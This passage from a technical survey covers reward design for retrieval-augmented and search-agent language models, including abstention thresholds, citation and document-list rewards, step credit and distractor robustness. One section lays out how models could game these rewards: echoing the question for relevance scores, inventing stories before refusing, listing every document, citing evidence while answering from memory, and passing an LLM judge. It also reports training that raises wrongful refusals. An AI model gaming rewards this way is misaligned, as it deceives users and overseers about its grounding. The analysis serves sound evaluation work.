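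The schedule does not affect the conditions under which refusing is better than answering. If $s$ is the probability that the documents are sufficient and $a$ is the model's accuracy when they are, then always answering is better than always refusing when $s > 1/(1+a)$, as the earlier comparison implies. At $a = 0.75$, answering is better only if the documents are more than about 57 per cent likely to be sufficient.

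Rajapakse and de Rijke trained on BeerQA and tested on BeerQA, StrategyQA and two biomedical datasets, BioASQ and PubMedQA. They also trained a model without the relevance reward. The table gives averages over the four datasets, in per cent.

| Test setting | Before training | Without relevance reward | RSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold documents only: correct | 43.3 | 48.5 | 54.4 |
| Gold documents only: wrongful refusals | 9.9 | 35.9 | 28.2 |
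| With distractors: correct | 40.0 | 44.1 | 53.5 |
| With distractors: wrongful refusals | 17.0 | 46.9 | 36.3 |
| Gold documents replaced: correct refusals | 62.7 | 94.6 | 90.3 |

RSRR raised correct refusals by 27.6 points and accuracy with distractors by 13.5 points. The paper's abstract gives the relative gains as 43.3 and 39.8 per cent, but they are about 44 and 34 per cent when calculated from the averages in the table.

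The relevance reward mainly made the model more willing to answer. Compared with the run without it, wrongful refusals fell by 8 to 11 points, correct answers rose by 6 to 9 points, and correct refusals fell by 4 points. RSRR still wrongly refused more questions than the untrained model, almost three times as many with only gold documents and about twice as many with distractors.

StrategyQA, where some of the refusals may be justified, accounts for much of that increase. Without it, the average rate of wrongful refusals with distractors is 19.8 per cent for RSRR and 16.9 per cent before training. With gold documents only, the figures are 19.4 and 10.2 per cent. The published StrategyQA figures with distractors show RSRR answering 34.5 per cent of questions correctly and refusing 85.6 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot describe the same set of responses.

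The results on BeerQA are more convincing. With distractors, the relevance reward raised correct answers from 49.8 to 67.8 per cent and lowered wrongful refusals from 28.7 to 16.2 per cent. The remaining responses were wrong answers, and their share fell from about 21 to 16 per cent. So on the dataset used for training, the relevance reward did more than turn refusals into guesses.

### Requiring a quotation before the answer

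In GRACE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, the model either quotes the sentences that support an answer and then answers, or declares the evidence insufficient and optionally answers from memory. The reward is "gated", meaning that a response must pass each stage before the next one counts.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong choice | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
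| Correctly chooses to quote and answer | 1.5 plus the content reward |

The content reward is $\alpha$ times the overlap between the quoted and reference evidence, plus $\beta$ times the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues measure overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the model's text, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. ROUGE-L combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

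The reward implies a break-even point for quoting and answering. Let $s$ again be the chance that the documents are sufficient, and $c$ the average content reward when they are. Quoting and answering earns $0.5 + s(1+c)$ on average, and declaring the evidence insufficient earns $0.5 + (1-s)$. Answering is therefore better when

$$s(1+c) > 1-s, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad s > \frac{1}{2+c}$$

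The threshold is 50 per cent if the model earns no content reward, 40 per cent at $c = 0.5$ and 33 per cent at $c = 1$. As the model gets better at quoting and answering, the reward therefore encourages it to answer when the evidence is more doubtful. RSRR's correctness reward instead favours abstention, since its threshold never falls below 50 per cent. Zhao and colleagues do not report $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the actual threshold is unknown. They also train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation, which can shift the threshold further.

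They trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on examples with a mix of sufficient and insufficient evidence. They then tested the models on 500 HotpotQA questions and 1,451 QASPER questions, with three retrieved passages each. A question counted as unanswerable if the retriever had missed the gold passages, which happened for 204 HotpotQA questions and 251 QASPER questions. The table shows the percentage of answerable questions that each model got right and the percentage of unanswerable ones that it refused. A larger model graded the responses. The untrained models saw three worked examples in the prompt, and the supervised models learned to copy reference responses to the same training examples.

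| Model | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: refused | QASPER: correct | QASPER: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 89.5 | 60.8 | 78.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 84.1 | 44.1 | 62.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen, GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama, untrained | 27.4 | 89.2 | 70.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama, supervised | 87.5 | 50.5 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| Llama, GRACE | 88.9 | 44.6 | 70.1 | 74.5 |

On QASPER, GRACE raised refusals by 33 points for Qwen and 44 for Llama, with little loss of correct answers. On HotpotQA, Qwen improved slightly on both measures, but Llama's refusals fell by half, from 89.2 to 44.6 per cent. The untrained Llama model answered only 27.4 per cent of answerable questions correctly, probably because it refused most of them, so some fall was desirable. But GRACE seems to have reduced Llama's refusals too much, since the supervised Llama model refused more unanswerable questions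 and had slightly higher overall accuracy (72.4 against 70.8 per cent).

The lower refusal rates on HotpotQA may come from questions for which the retriever found only one of the two paragraphs needed. This probably happened often, and GRACE's training data has no such examples.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the content reward and retrained Qwen for HotpotQA.

| Content reward | Correct answers (%) | Evidence overlap (0–100) | Refusals (%) |
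|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 91.6 | 70.4 | 66.2 |
| Equal weights for evidence and answer | 89.2 | 60.8 | 56.4 |
| Exact match instead of overlap | 92.6 | 21.8 | 62.8 |

With the exact-match reward, a quotation earned nothing unless it matched the reference word for word. Exact matches were probably so rare that the reward did little to improve the model's quotations. The model's answers were as good as GRACE's, but its quotations overlapped far less with the reference evidence. So a model can learn to answer well from documents without learning to show which sentences support the answer. Some of the difference in overlap may be stylistic, though, because GRACE rewards quoting exactly as much text as the human annotators marked.

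Zhao and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to search. On HotpotQA, those models were about 70 per cent accurate in judging whether the evidence was sufficient, compared with 83.7 per cent for GRACE. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to outcome rewards, but they gave the search models only one turn and counted a request to search as a refusal. Those models had learned to search again when evidence was weak, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

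### Rewarding the choice of documents

A designer can also ask the model for a list of document numbers and score that list, instead of comparing sentences. *Effective and Transparent RAG* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARENA, which trains a model to list the passages it will use, explain how they lead to the answer, and then give a short answer. The response earns 1 point for the right format and 1 for an answer that matches the reference. The list earns 1 point if it is exactly right, 0.5 if it overlaps with the right one, and 0 otherwise. Full marks on all three add a bonus of 10, for a total of 13.

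In GRPO, the bonus can penalize correct answers with incomplete lists. For example, a group of eight might contain two responses with the right answer and a complete list, two with the right answer but an incomplete list, and four with a wrong answer and an incomplete list.

| Response | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3 | +1.35 | 13 | +1.73 |
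| Right answer, incomplete list | 2.5 | +0.58 | 2.5 | −0.44 |
| Wrong answer, incomplete list | 1.5 | −0.96 | 1.5 | −0.64 |

With the bonus, training discourages a right answer with the wrong evidence almost as much as it discourages a wrong answer. If no response in the group is perfect, the bonus has no effect and the right answers still have a positive advantage.

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 25,000 multi-hop questions. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 48.4 to 62.8 per cent on HotpotQA, from 33.4 to 66.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 25.2 to 40.0 on MuSiQue. GRPO with only format and answer rewards reached 53.4, 62.0 and 33.2 per cent. That run also used a different response format and KL penalty, so rewarding the list may not explain the whole gap of 4 to 9 points.

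ARENA gives the model no reason to abstain, because a refusal earns the same reward as a wrong answer with the same list. The break-even probability is therefore zero. Zhao and colleagues tested the two published ARENA models on their unanswerable questions. The Llama model refused none of the HotpotQA questions and 0.4 per cent of the QASPER questions, while the Qwen model refused 9.3 and 8.0 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B with ARENA themselves, and its refusal rate fell from 60.8 to 38.7 per cent on HotpotQA and from 42.2 to 20.7 per cent on QASPER. All three models still got 88 to 91 per cent of the answerable HotpotQA questions right.

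Zhao and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. A simpler explanation is that ARENA's reward always favours attempting an answer, so the model learned to give one. It learned to pick the right documents but not to notice when they were missing.

### How a model could game these rewards

A model can sometimes earn an evidence reward without using the evidence. Rajapakse and de Rijke did not evaluate the reasoning their model writes, so the weaknesses of RSRR below are inferences from its formula.

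RSRR's relevance reward subtracts the score of the most relevant document, which is the same for every response to a given prompt. The subtraction therefore cannot change which of two responses earns more. PPO's value function can also learn to predict this score from the prompt, which leaves the subtraction with little effect on the advantages. In effect, the reward favors reasoning that RankLLaMA scores as relevant to the question. RankLLaMA never compares the reasoning with the documents, so an explanation from memory earns as much as the same explanation drawn from them. Rajapakse and de Rijke write that the reward "promotes faithful multi-document integration", but the formula does not guarantee this.

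Repeating the question may be an easy way for a language model to score well. For example, it might write, "The Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before 'Apple' came out had an earlier band, and the question asks for its name." This adds nothing to the question, but a ranking model might rate it as highly relevant because it repeats many of the question's words. Training would still favor correct answers, because a right answer earns up to 14 points more than a wrong one, so the language model's accuracy might not reveal the problem. One check would be to submit the question itself as the reasoning and see whether it outscores the documents.

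The relevance reward also applies when the documents contain no answer. Suppose the best of the replacement documents scores 2.5. Honest reasoning that none of them names Wood's earlier band might score 3.0, while a confident story about an invented band might score 5.0. The model must still write NO-RES to earn the correctness reward, but it earns two more points if it tells the story first. The user would then see an explanation that seems to answer the question, followed by a refusal. A designer could avoid this by applying the relevance reward only to answerable questions, or by rewarding an accurate account of what is missing, as Liang and colleagues do.

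A model rewarded for quotations and lists may include too much. Zhao and colleagues' overlap score discourages this. If the reference evidence is 40 words long and the passages contain 300, quoting everything gives perfect recall but only 13 per cent precision, for a score of 0.24. Quoting only five of the 40 reference words scores 0.22. The exact-match model's overlap of 21.8 could therefore come from quoting far too much or far too little.

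Ren and colleagues' score for lists is easier to game because a list of every document always earns 0.5. Suppose a model that selects documents carefully gets the list exactly right with probability $x$ and misses every gold document with probability $z$. It earns

$$x + 0.5(1 - x - z) = 0.5 + 0.5(x - z)$$

so listing everything earns more when $z$ is greater than $x$. A weak model might be in this position early in training. The bonus makes careful selection more attractive, but only if the model sometimes gets both the list and the answer right.

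Liu and colleagues score lists in the same way but without the bonus. By the end of training, their smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) earned an average of 0.48 for its lists and 0.07 for its answers. The list score is close to what the model would earn by listing every document, but it could also come from usually naming one gold document and missing another. Their 7-billion-parameter model earned 0.93 for its lists and 0.82 for its answers.

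Neither kind of reward prevents a model from citing the right evidence and then answering from memory, because neither depends on whether the answer follows from the evidence. GRACE adds the quotation score to the answer score, and ARENA gives its bonus whenever the list and the answer are both right.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Liu and colleagues try to reward that connection with CRAFT, a method that uses GRPO and a second language model as a judge. The trained model writes a plan, a list of documents, its reasoning and an answer. As well as rewards for the format, the list and the answer, it earns a quarter of a point for each of these checks that it passes:

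1. The reasoning follows the plan.
2. The reasoning cites at least one document and only documents on the list.
3. The answer follows from the reasoning.
4. The cited documents support the claims in the reasoning.

In testing, the same judge gives a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the whole response is faithful, meaning consistent with itself and supported by the documents. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and the second is the percentage of responses that the judge marks as faithful.

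| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

The judge's reward improved faithfulness by about 2 points and did not reduce accuracy. Most of the overall improvement in faithfulness came from the other rewards, which accounted for 23.5 of the 25.4 points gained on MuSiQue.

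A simpler version of the experiment suggests that even an outcome reward can produce responses that the judge rates as faithful. Here the model wrote only its reasoning and an answer, and earned rewards only for the format and a correct answer. The judge rated 81.7 per cent of its MuSiQue responses as faithful, and 93.0 and 91.3 per cent on the other two datasets. These figures are close to those for CRAFT without the judge's reward, though the judge has fewer things to check when there is no plan or list. Before training, the simpler format also scored much higher than the full one (76.5 against 58.5 per cent on MuSiQue), so much of CRAFT's gain may come from learning to keep the four parts consistent.

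Two human annotators checked 500 of the trained model's MuSiQue responses and agreed with the judge on 90 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the check. But most responses passed, which makes high agreement easier to reach. On the fourth check, the annotators found unsupported claims in 108 responses, and the judge had passed 25 of these. A model trained with this judge would therefore receive the reward for supported claims on nearly a quarter of the responses that contain unsupported ones. Because the same judge scores the model in both training and testing, the test can also miss any flaw that the model has learned to get past the judge.

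A faithful response is not always correct. On MuSiQue, the judge rated 83.9 per cent of the full model's responses as faithful, but only 53.1 per cent had an answer that matched the reference. So at least 30.8 per cent were rated faithful without an exact match. Some of these answers may have been right but worded differently.

These measurements describe only the text the model writes. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim to recover the computation that produced the answer. A model could settle on "Malfunkshun" from memory and then write a well-supported explanation that passes every check. GRACE puts the quotation before the answer, but this order does not rule out that possibility, because the reward ignores any thinking the model writes before the quotation, and the model may choose its answer there.

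Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write only an answer, which gives indirect evidence about how much the written reasoning matters. Its answers matched the reference on 50.0 per cent of MuSiQue questions and 59.8 per cent of HotpotQA questions, 3 to 4 points below full CRAFT, and on 60.3 per cent of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, 18 points below. The written steps therefore seem to improve accuracy considerably on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while on the other two datasets the model can find most of its correct answers without them. Because the answer-only model was trained differently, these results do not show how the full model reaches its answers.

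A more direct test would be to replace "Malfunkshun" with an invented name in every document and ask the question again. If the model quotes the altered sentence but still answers "Malfunkshun", the answer came from memory. If it gives the invented name, it used the documents, but it could still have chosen the answer before writing the explanation. To test that, a researcher could change the name partway through the model's reasoning, let the model finish, and see whether the answer changes.

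## Rewarding the steps of a search and the decision to stop

The evidence rewards for supplied documents leave the searching to someone else. A search agent finds its own documents in a loop, which Goel, Udathu and colleagues describe in *S3-R1* (2026):

1. The model writes some reasoning and then a query between special tags.
2. A search engine runs the query, and the software adds the results to the model's text.
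3. The model reads the results and either writes another query or gives its final answer. The loop also ends if the model reaches a limit on searches.

Training updates skip the retrieved text, because the model did not write it.

Suppose an agent gets the question about the Mother Love Bone singer's earlier band. Its first search finds the paragraph naming Andrew Wood. Its second search, for "Andrew Wood early career", returns a page about a different Andrew Wood. For the third search, the agent adds "Seattle singer" to the query, finds the "Return to Olympus" paragraph, and answers "Malfunkshun".

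An outcome reward gives this response 1 point without showing which searches helped. Determining that is the problem of credit assignment. Suppose the agent responds four times, always starting with the same successful search, and only the response above ends correctly. GRPO gives every token in that response an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the other three −0.58. The failed second search gets 1.73, so the model learns to repeat it. The useful first search gets 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which roughly cancel out, so the model learns almost nothing about it.

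### What an outcome reward can teach

Some of this noise averages out over thousands of questions, because useful searches appear more often in correct responses. Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on this averaging and rewards only the final answer. Goel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on MuSiQue, allowing five searches with five documents each. Exact-match accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 1.5 to 25.4 per cent. Recall, the share of gold documents that the agent found, rose from 24.3 to 53.8 per cent, although the agent was not directly rewarded for finding them.

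Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* that an outcome reward can also teach a model to join facts. They supplied the documents, so the experiment tests joining facts without searching for them. They used programs to generate 10,000 training questions about fictional people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Each question came with articles on all 25 people in its fictional world. They trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, improved its word-overlap scores on five realistic multi-hop benchmarks by 56 to 131 per cent. Because the training set was fictional, the model could not have learned any facts relevant to the benchmarks from it.

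Some of the gain could come from learning the answer format, so Kabra and colleagues trained other copies of the models with a reward for format alone. On HotpotQA, this raised the smallest model's score only from 0.36 to 0.38, while training on synthetic maths problems raised it to 0.48. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, format could explain most of the improvement, because the score rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with the format reward and to 0.67 with the maths problems.

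The models' reasoning also mentioned the correct intermediate answers more often as training went on. This suggests that they completed more of the hops, although a model could also score higher by naming more people and places. Training on maths and logic puzzles also brought gains, which suggests that the models learned something broader than joining facts, perhaps to work more carefully step by step. There is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve multi-hop reasoning in small models, but weaker evidence that the specific skill they learn is joining facts.

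### Rewarding the documents that a search finds

S3-R1 adds document recall to the outcome reward:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{EM}} + R_{\text{recall}}}{2}$$

Here $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{recall}}$ is the share of gold documents found across all searches. Suppose that in the group of four, one wrong response found both paragraphs and the other two found only the first. The rewards are then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training no longer discourages the response that found both paragraphs but misread them.

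But the advantage still applies to the whole response, so the failed second search gets an advantage of 1.63. The reward scores the outcome in more detail, but it doesn't score individual searches or reasoning steps as a true step reward would. It also gives the same 0.5 to a correct answer from memory with no documents found and a wrong answer with all of them found.

Goel and colleagues also made new training questions from the 10,000 that were hardest for their trained agent or that it answered least consistently. For each one, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, write a different question from the same documents. Gemini then answered each new question twice, once from the gold documents and once from the top 40 search results. They kept the question if the two answers were similar enough, which suggested that the search engine could find the evidence.

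The table gives exact-match accuracy and recall in per cent, averaged over eight attempts per question. CofCA contains multi-hop questions rewritten so that memorized facts do not help.

| Benchmark | Search-R1 | S3-R1, original questions | S3-R1, with new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 25.4 / 53.8 | 31.7 / 60.5 | 34.5 / 61.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.8 / 73.1 | 47.5 / 77.7 | 51.9 / 83.8 |
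| HotpotQA | 29.8 / 56.3 | 44.1 / 72.1 | 48.3 / 78.1 |
| CofCA | 18.4 / 38.2 | 35.8 / 46.4 | 45.5 / 49.7 |

Goel and colleagues changed the clipping as well as the reward between the first and second columns, so the difference between these columns does not isolate the effect of the recall reward. Their Search-R1 runs were prone to collapse, and more stable training may account for much of the gain. The effect of the new questions is clearer because the last two columns share a reward and optimizer settings. This effect ranges from 3 points on MuSiQue to 10 on CofCA.

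Training on the new questions alone produced no progress. Kabra and colleagues' models did learn from synthetic questions alone, but those questions required between one and nine hops. Easy questions may be necessary early on, when a weak model rarely answers a hard one correctly.

### SEEDS: rewarding the decision to open a document

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEEDS*, attach rewards to individual actions. Their agent first sees a short preview of each search result, then chooses which documents to open in full. A correct final answer earns 1, and the choices earn a selection bonus:

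- +0.15 for opening a useful document for the first time
- −0.05 for opening a useless document
- −0.15 for each useful document that appeared in a preview but that the agent never opened, if the final answer is wrong

The total bonus is capped at ±0.6. For HotpotQA, the useful documents are the gold ones, so the agent earns credit for the Mother Love Bone paragraph even though it does not contain the answer.

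If a document is useful with probability $q$, the expected reward for opening it is $0.15q - 0.05(1-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is above 25 per cent. The third rule makes opening more attractive when the agent is likely to answer incorrectly. If it is certain to answer incorrectly, the threshold falls to 14 per cent. If it can answer correctly from a preview, it receives no penalty for leaving the document closed.

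In the Wood example, the three openings earn 0.15, −0.05 and 0.15. The penalty is for opening the wrong page, not for the failed query that returned it, so an agent that recognizes from the preview that the page is useless can avoid the penalty by not opening it. The penalty of 0.05 is small compared with the reward for the final answer, which the useless opening also shares. This is because Liu, Xu and colleagues train with PPO, using settings under which an action's advantage includes all later rewards, minus the value function's prediction.

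Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 900 example searches and then with PPO on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. During PPO, the share of visible useful documents that the agent opened on HotpotQA rose from 42 to 88 per cent, and the share of opened documents that were useful rose from 35 to 46 per cent. These figures come from training questions, but both moved in the intended direction.

Answers improved only slightly, with an average exact match of 39.3 per cent against 37.1 for the baseline, and results varied by dataset. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe no run without the selection bonus, so it is unclear how much of the 2.2-point gain came from the bonus. Previews alone helped an untrained 32-billion-parameter model at least as much. With previews, it opened about three documents per question and scored 41.6 per cent. When it read the top three results of every search instead, it read nearly eight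 documents per question and scored 37.5 per cent.

### TRACE: estimating the value of each turn

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, need no labels for useful documents. They measure how much each search raises the probability of the reference answer. After every turn, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the text so far and gives the log-probability of the reference answer, averaged over its tokens. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be this average after $k$ turns. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$, and the next turn earns

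$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A turn that halves the gap earns a credit of 0.69 regardless of the gap's size, a turn that leaves it unchanged earns 0, and a turn that widens it earns a negative credit. The credits for a whole search add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $d_0$ is the gap at the start and $d_T$ is the gap after the last of $T$ turns, so adding useless turns cannot increase the total.

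Suppose the gap in the Wood example starts at 4 and becomes 2, 2.2 and 0.25 after the three searches. The table compares the credit each search gets directly under three methods. The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Search | Outcome reward (GRPO) | SEEDS bonus | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, finds Wood | +1.73 | +0.15 | +0.69 |
| Second, finds the wrong Wood | +1.73 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
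| Third, finds his band | +1.73 | +0.15 | +2.17 |

In the full method, Tao and colleagues average each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, giving later turns less weight, because a search may turn up a link that proves useful only when the agent opens it later. In the example, the credits become 0.82, 0.91 and 2.17. The failed search now gets more credit than the first search because it comes just before the successful one.

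Each token's advantage is the usual GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times the turn's credit, which also includes a share of the final result for turns near the end. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the outcome part of the advantage is −0.38 for each failed response. An early search that halves the gap offsets only about 0.06 of that if the next two turns find nothing, because the averaging dilutes its credit. The turn credit softens the penalty for useful searches in failed responses but usually does not reverse it. It matters more when all eight responses fail, because the outcome part is then zero and the turn credit is the only training signal. This may be why accuracy began to rise earlier with TRACE than with GRPO.

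Tao and colleagues compared the two methods using the same models, training questions and search tools. Their main test, BrowseComp-Plus, requires long searches of a fixed collection of web documents. The average also includes three tests on the live web. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
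| Qwen3 4B, average of four tests | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, average of four tests | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

This is the best evidence of the three that step rewards help, because the other training conditions match and the gain appears at two model sizes. The gain is still modest compared with what the outcome reward achieved alone. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that also uses only the outcome reward, reached 39.7 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus with the larger model, and its gain over GRPO was about half of TRACE's.

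A page can raise the probability of the answer without supporting it. For example, a page that lists Malfunkshun among Seattle bands could earn credit without mentioning Wood. TRACE also needs a reference answer, so it has no obvious way to credit a search on an unanswerable question.

### Search again, answer or abstain

S3-R1, SEEDS and TRACE give no reward for abstaining, so their break-even probability is zero, as with ARENA. AWA-RL does reward its search agent for abstaining, but the reward depends on the difficulty of the question, not on what the search found.

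An agent that may abstain has three choices after each search. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.5, and each search costs 0.04. The agent has identified Wood but not his earlier band, and a guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. Another search finds the missing paragraph with probability $q$, which raises the chance of a correct answer to 90 per cent. If the search fails, the agent can still abstain. Searching once more therefore beats abstaining now when

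$$0.9q + 0.5(1-q) - 0.04 > 0.5$$

or when $q$ is above 10 per cent. Guessing is the worst choice throughout, since it earns 0.2.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a simpler rule, under which the model stops partway through a response and abstains as soon as the estimated value of continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of continuing is the probability that the finished answer will be correct. They prove that, if the estimate is exact, the rule never earns less on average than always finishing, because the model abstains only when abstaining is worth more than continuing.

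The method was tested on maths problems, not on search. A small network uses the model's internal state at every token to predict whether the final answer will be right. The results below are for OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with the threshold set so that the model abstained on 90 per cent of them.

| Model | Correct when answering everything | Best earlier method | Stopping rule |
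|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The last two columns give accuracy on the 10 per cent of problems that the model still answered. On easier school maths, accuracy rose from about 88 per cent to 92 per cent when the model refused one problem in ten. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose as abstentions increased, and a lower reward for abstaining leads to fewer abstentions. These results suggest that a lower reward reduces accuracy on the remaining answers, although Davidov and colleagues write that it increases it.

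The rule could stop a search agent too soon because it calculates the value of continuing as if the agent had to answer at the end. This leaves out the option to search once more and then abstain. In the example, an agent that searches again and always answers is right with probability $0.9q + 0.2(1-q)$, which exceeds 0.5 only when $q$ is above 43 per cent. For any $q$ between 10 and 43 per cent, the rule makes the agent abstain even though the expected gain from another search exceeds the penalty for it. Search agents need a value estimate that includes the option to abstain later.

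### Failed searches and absent evidence

A failed search lowers $q$, but it does not show that the evidence is absent. The query may be poor, the search engine may rank the right page too low, or the page may be missing from the collection. Let $e$ be the initial probability that the evidence is in the collection, and $h$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. If searches succeed or fail independently, the probability that the evidence exists after $n$ failures is

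$$\frac{e(1-h)^n}{e(1-h)^n + 1 - e}$$

If $e = 0.8$ and five searches have failed, the probability that the evidence exists falls to 11 per cent with a good search engine ($h = 0.5$), but only to 64 per cent with a poor one ($h = 0.15$). The chance that a sixth search succeeds is this probability times $h$, which is 5.6 per cent with the good engine and 9.6 per cent with the poor one. Both are below the threshold in the example, so the agent should abstain in both cases, but only the good engine's failures give it much reason to think that the evidence is missing. The agent could accurately say "I did not find this" in either case, but "there is no record of this" would probably be false with the poor engine. Failed searches are even weaker evidence of absence when the queries are nearly the same, because such searches tend to fail together.

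Training labels can hide the difference between evidence that is absent and evidence that a search missed. Zhang and Sun delete the evidence from the whole collection, so no query can find it. If a designer instead labels a question unanswerable because one retriever missed the gold documents, a search agent earns a reward for giving up when a better query might find them.

### Searching too long and stopping too early

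In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a search tool fails. They gave seven agents HotpotQA questions and up to eight actions each, and replaced some or all of the search results with paragraphs from other questions. The agents whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7 per cent of questions and kept searching on the rest.

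Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results on 284 questions and answered only one of them without being forced. When the software forced it to answer, it got 114 right. Forcing an answer at that point raised its average success across six patterns of tool failure from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent. Putting the same rule in the prompt was only partly effective. A Search-R1 agent also largely failed to use the evidence to decide when to stop, which is unsurprising because its reward does not penalize extra searches.

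These correct answers came from memory or guesses, since the failing tool supplied no evidence. A model that answered only from evidence would have abstained or looked elsewhere. Zhang, Wan and colleagues did not test a reward for abstaining, but they did test a second search tool with an intact copy of the documents, so the evidence was available even when the first tool failed throughout. By their fourth action, Llama 3.1 8B had switched tools on only 17 per cent of questions and Qwen2.5 7B on 49 per cent. The two larger Qwen3 models usually switched at the first useless result.

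Other agents stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from SeekBench that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5 per cent of cases. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test in which agents shop for the best product, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 episodes of the hard version. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product rather than the best one.

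The two failures may have a common cause. Agents seem to stop when they find something plausible, whether or not it is enough, and to keep searching when they don't. Zhang, Wan and colleagues' data fit this explanation. At the same point in a search, the open models were less likely to answer if all the results so far had been useless than if at least one had been useful.

A flat penalty per search would correct only unnecessary searching and could make the agent more likely to stop too early. *SAAS* (2026) adjusts the penalty for each question by comparing responses written with and without search, so that it can target searches the agent does not need. It teaches reasoning first and adds the penalty later, because an early penalty can suppress searching altogether. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) ends the search after several results in a row add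 little, and forces one more search if the agent tries to answer while further evidence still seems valuable.

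## Robustness to distractor documents and how to measure it

Accuracy on the gold documents alone overstates how well a model will do in use, where searches also return distractors. Distractor robustness is the change in performance on the same questions when a tester adds distractors to the gold documents. If a model answers a share $A_0$ of the questions correctly from the gold documents alone and a share $A_1$ with distractors added, the absolute drop is $A_0 - A_1$ and the relative drop is $(A_0 - A_1)/A_0$. These measures can rank two models differently, as in this invented example.

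| | Gold only | With distractors | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 20% |
| Model B | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25% |

Model A gives more correct answers with distractors and has the smaller relative drop, but Model B has the smaller absolute drop. Someone choosing a model should look first at accuracy with distractors. The drops are more useful for measuring how distractors affect a model, but they can mislead on their own, since a model that refuses every question has an absolute drop of zero. They are also net figures, so Model A's drop of 18 points could mean that it lost 18 correct answers in every 100 questions and gained none, or that it lost 25 and gained 7.

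Accuracy without distractors is a poor substitute for measuring robustness to them. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) compares a model trained to write out its reasoning with one trained to give only an answer. Adding four distractors lowered the reasoning model's score from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent and the answer-only model's from 92.0 to 38.4 per cent.

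### Kinds of distractor

Results also depend on what the tester adds. For the question about Andrew Wood's earlier band, there are four main possibilities:

- A random document has nothing to do with the question, such as a page on a river in Peru.
- A near-miss is a real document that a search returns because it shares the question's words or subject, such as a page on another Seattle band.
- A written hard negative is text that someone, usually a language model, composes to look useful. It might describe an invented singer who died just before his album came out.
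- A contradicting document gives a different answer, such as a paragraph that names some other group as Wood's earlier band.

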